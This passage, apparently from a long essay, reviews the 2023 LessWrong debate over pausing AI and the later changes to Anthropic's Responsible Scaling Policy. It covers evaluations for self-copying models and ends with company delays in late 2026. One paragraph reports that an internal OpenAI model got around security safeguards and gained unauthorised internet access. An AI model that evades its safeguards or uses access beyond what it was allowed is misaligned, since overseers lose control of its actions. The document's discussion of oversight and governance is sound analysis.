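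"OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down", by Tamsin Leake, came 138th. A reviewer, apparently of this post, found it "spot-on", especially the argument that safety teams are of little use if they can't stop work on capabilities. Leake and Yudkowsky both wanted the leading labs to stop, so agreement with that conclusion can't explain why their posts finished 132 places apart. The fame of Yudkowsky and TIME, the detail of his proposal and the public debate it started may all have contributed.

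### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, made that year's main case against a pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", published on the EA Forum. Belrose argued that a pause would hold back alignment research by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push capabilities work into secrecy or into countries with looser rules, and make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely once the pause ended.

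Belrose's evidence on research came from the years before GPT-3, which she called the last "pause". Before 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She judged the results poor and noted that MIRI itself had admitted failure.

The comparison is loose, because researchers in a pause that began in 2023 would still have had GPT-4 to experiment on. But it weakens the case for Yudkowsky's plan more than the case for a six-month pause. He was asking for decades to solve alignment, and his own institute had already spent many years on theory without success. Supporters of a long moratorium need some reason to expect the next decades of research to go better.

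Belrose's essay was posted on the EA Forum, and the Review covers LessWrong posts, so its absence from the final table doesn't show that voters rejected it. The table does include two posts with related arguments. Steven Byrnes's reply to a later essay, in which Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control, came 55th, and Pope's long list of objections to Yudkowsky came 87th.

### The proposal in late 2026

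Yudkowsky's basic proposal has since become more specific, and a version of it has reached the US Congress. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, apparently also by Yudkowsky, describes a draft treaty that would gather the specialised chips for training and running large AIs into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published by Reason in November 2026, covers the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in early December, according to Newsweek's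 *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. The bill would be a national law, while Yudkowsky's plan depended on an alliance of nuclear powers willing to enforce the same limits abroad.

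## The 2023 Review: are responsible scaling policies a form of pause?

On 19 September 2023, six months after Yudkowsky's article, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its large training runs were among those Yudkowsky wanted to end. Under the policy, it would continue building larger models, test them for dangerous abilities, and stop training if its safeguards didn't keep up with those abilities. LessWrong members spent much of that autumn arguing over whether this was a practical form of pause or a way of avoiding one.

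### How the policy was meant to work

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set the safeguards required for models with a given degree of dangerous capability. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed an early ability to survive and copy itself without human help.

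Anthropic would check for self-copying by giving a model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. It would run such tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months, including during training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. If a model did too well, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards against theft and misuse before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

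The tests were also supposed to give early warning. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions a sixfold buffer, meaning that the alarm should go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If danger begins at 60 units, the alarm level is 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10 units, finds nothing, and tests again just below 40, which leaves room for about a 1.5-fold increase before the model becomes dangerous.

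Without the buffer, that margin doesn't exist. Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict a buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk.

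### Hubinger's case for conditions

Evan Hubinger, who had argued in 2022 for starting with small, clear agreements, now worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its scaling policy. In "RSPs are pauses done right", he wrote that he was in favour of pausing or stopping AI development and glad that people were campaigning for it, but he complained that they rarely said what would end the pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and Hubinger thought they should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He thought even a permanent stop would most likely come through a policy whose conditions nobody could meet.

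Hubinger also thought conditions would be easier to win support for. A company is more willing to give up what it might earn from a future model than what it already earns from an existing one. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can also accept the policy, because if they are right, it will never stop anything. Once most companies had signed up, governments could impose the same rules on the rest. Hubinger thought governments were good at handling cases where 80% of an industry follows a safety standard and 20% doesn't.

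The plan depends on what tests can measure. Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He considered capability evaluation mostly a solved problem, provided that testers fine-tune the model to bring out what it can do, but nobody could evaluate safety reliably. He therefore wanted companies to rely on capability evaluations at first, and later to prove that they understood their models well enough to notice anything wrong. He conceded that nobody knew how to test for such understanding, and that the plan would fail if nobody ever found a way.

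Several commenters thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. One, defending the open letter that had asked for a six-month pause, argued that a pause should come first and end only when someone has shown that it is safe to continue. Under a scaling policy, training continues until a test finds a danger, so a danger that nobody thought to test for would not stop it. I find no good answer to this in Hubinger's replies, which mostly rest on the hope that dangerous abilities will appear together and gradually enough for some test to catch them.

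Another commenter compared the demand for measurable conditions to neuroscience research on attention. Researchers there record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, because they can measure those things, but will admit privately that nobody knows what attention is. The commenter feared that AI tests would similarly create an appearance of understanding. Hubinger answered that he had said explicitly which tests nobody could yet do. A third participant suggested immediately requiring a test of understanding and letting named outside researchers decide whether any proposed test was good enough. Hubinger thought a test written that early would be too easy to game.

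On a podcast that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not helped Hubinger's case by calling a pause, whether indefinite or for a set period, an extreme position that made little sense to him.

### Campos's case for numbers

Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, had been working on European and international AI standards alongside risk managers from other industries. In "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", he wrote that risk managers normally decide how much risk is acceptable, search systematically for what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and add safeguards until the risk falls below the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best plants in operation achieve about once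 in a million.

Scaling policies had no such limit. One suggested threshold was whether a model would enable most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could. Nobody can answer that without a figure for acceptable risk. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction, and several answered above 1%, some as high as 5%. Even 1% is a hundred times the rate nuclear regulators allow for core damage, which is a far smaller disaster. But these were informal guesses from people Campos knew, so they support asking about the risk more than they support the 1% figure.

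Campos also objected to an exception he called the "white knight clause". ARC Evals, the testing group that developed the idea of scaling policies, would have let a company continue past its limits if a less careful rival was about to do something dangerous. He pointed out that every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, so any of them could use the exception. He welcomed Anthropic's weaker version of the exception, but still expected companies to promote undemanding policies under a reassuring name, and officials to accept them because they seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress.

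Campos's alternative is hard to apply to AI because nobody understands large language models nearly as well as engineers understand reactors, so a numerical estimate of AI risk might be little more than a guess. Campos agreed that the models are poorly understood but argued for estimating the risk anyway, since the nuclear industry also lacked data in the 1970s and got better at estimating risk with practice. Campos also argued that a company that can't show its risk is acceptable has, by normal standards, failed to make its case. Applied strictly, this standard would probably have stopped the training of the largest models in 2023, so Campos's risk management is closer to a pause than the policy Hubinger called a pause.

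### Would a company actually stop?

Raemon had raised a more practical problem in March 2023, before Anthropic published its scaling policy. "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard" discusses the plan to cautiously use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works only if a company can stop at the right moment. Raemon argued that stopping is very hard for an organisation, because managers and staff must agree on what would make them stop and stick to it while competitors advance and colleagues press to continue. A scaling policy might help by setting the conditions for stopping in advance, provided the company doesn't reconsider them when the time comes.

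In "What's up with 'Responsible Scaling Policies'?", Oliver Habryka discussed the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They talked about the name, which seems to assume that scaling can be responsible, and about how well anyone can tell whether a model could threaten humanity.

### Ranks and reviews

| Post | Rank of 214 |
|---|---|
| Raemon, "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard" | 32nd |
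| "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust" | 152nd |
| Hubinger, "RSPs are pauses done right" | 158th |
| Habryka, "What's up with 'Responsible Scaling Policies'?" | 176th |
| Campos, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" | 210th |

Raemon's post deals with a problem that any plan to stop would face, which may be why voters ranked it so far above the others. The rest finished in the bottom third, whichever side they took. Hubinger's post ranked 52 places above Campos's, but ranks that low are weak evidence of who won the argument.

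Holden Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready", which had about 200 karma, and Paul Christiano's post on scaling policies and regulation are both missing from the results. Either post may have lacked a review or enough nominations, but *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives no reason. Both men supported scaling policies while saying that a worldwide halt would be better if the world could agree on one. Voters therefore could not rank the two best-known posts defending the policies as second best to a halt.

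The review of Hubinger's post, apparently by Greenblatt, dates from early 2025. The reviewer found the post mostly reasonable but thought the title was wrong about voluntary policies, since companies were unlikely to pause on their own for as long as it took to reach a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought policies imposed through international regulation could be "pauses done right". The plan also looked worse to the reviewer than it had in 2023, because even Anthropic had not yet set out its ASL-4 requirements and there was no likely path to getting 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time. Hubinger replied that government regulation was the second step of his plan. The reviewer accepted this but still wanted the post to state plainly that voluntary policies would probably not be enough.

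Raemon said he particularly liked Greenblatt's review of Anthropic's announcement. In a review of his own post, Campos thought he had been right that the policies would become an anchor in policy discussions, and noted that better names for them had come into use. But he had not foreseen that the policies would start a useful debate about what companies should commit to.

### How the promise to pause changed

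In October 2024 Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules supporting it. According to Anthropic's changelog, the ability to self-copy no longer triggered ASL-3 and only prompted further testing, because the company had decided that the level of ability it originally chose didn't justify the stronger safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. In March 2025, about two months after the review's complaint about ASL-4, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below.

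Some of these changes were sensible corrections to a first attempt. A more serious change in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The 2023 policy had ruled out using the risk from other companies' models as an excuse. Campos had warned about much the same exception.

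Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company no longer committed to doing the second unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

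In the version of its responsible scaling policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or be part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
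- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither applies in a close race against even one careless rival, the case that worries most people. The policy resembles the middle version of Grace's race game, in which each side does best by copying the other. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It must also publish regular reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The 2025 review had called voluntary policies useful if companies were open about when they would proceed without reasonable safety, and the new policy is an improvement on that point.

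People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many outsiders thought it had, and that some now considered companies' safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the EA Forum, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky said in an interview that the policies were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did. His account is hard to reconcile with the original policy's sentence about pausing, but that policy also included the right to revise it. Hubinger had treated the conditions as more binding than a company's own policy can be.

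### The delays of late 2026

Companies have since delayed training anyway. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI held back its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

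No scaling policy seems to have required either delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic had recently decided on a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models, and did not mention the policy. He also wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show the clear lead its policy calls for. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

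Two other delays look more like what Hubinger had in mind, because in each case Anthropic waited when a specific safeguard fell short. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. But both delays affected the use of models that already existed, and Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

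These decisions count against the strongest version of Raemon's worry, since a leading company did slow down despite competitive pressure. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for years. Its chief executive wanted to slow AI development, but still called pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Governments have taken up part of Hubinger's plan. According to GovAI, companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them write it themselves. Amodei now wants Congress to go further. Johnson reports that Amodei favours blocking the training and deployment of new models until developers have safeguards to match, with a federal body deciding when a pause is warranted. Such an American law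 would take the decision to pause away from the companies, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei hopes for coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.
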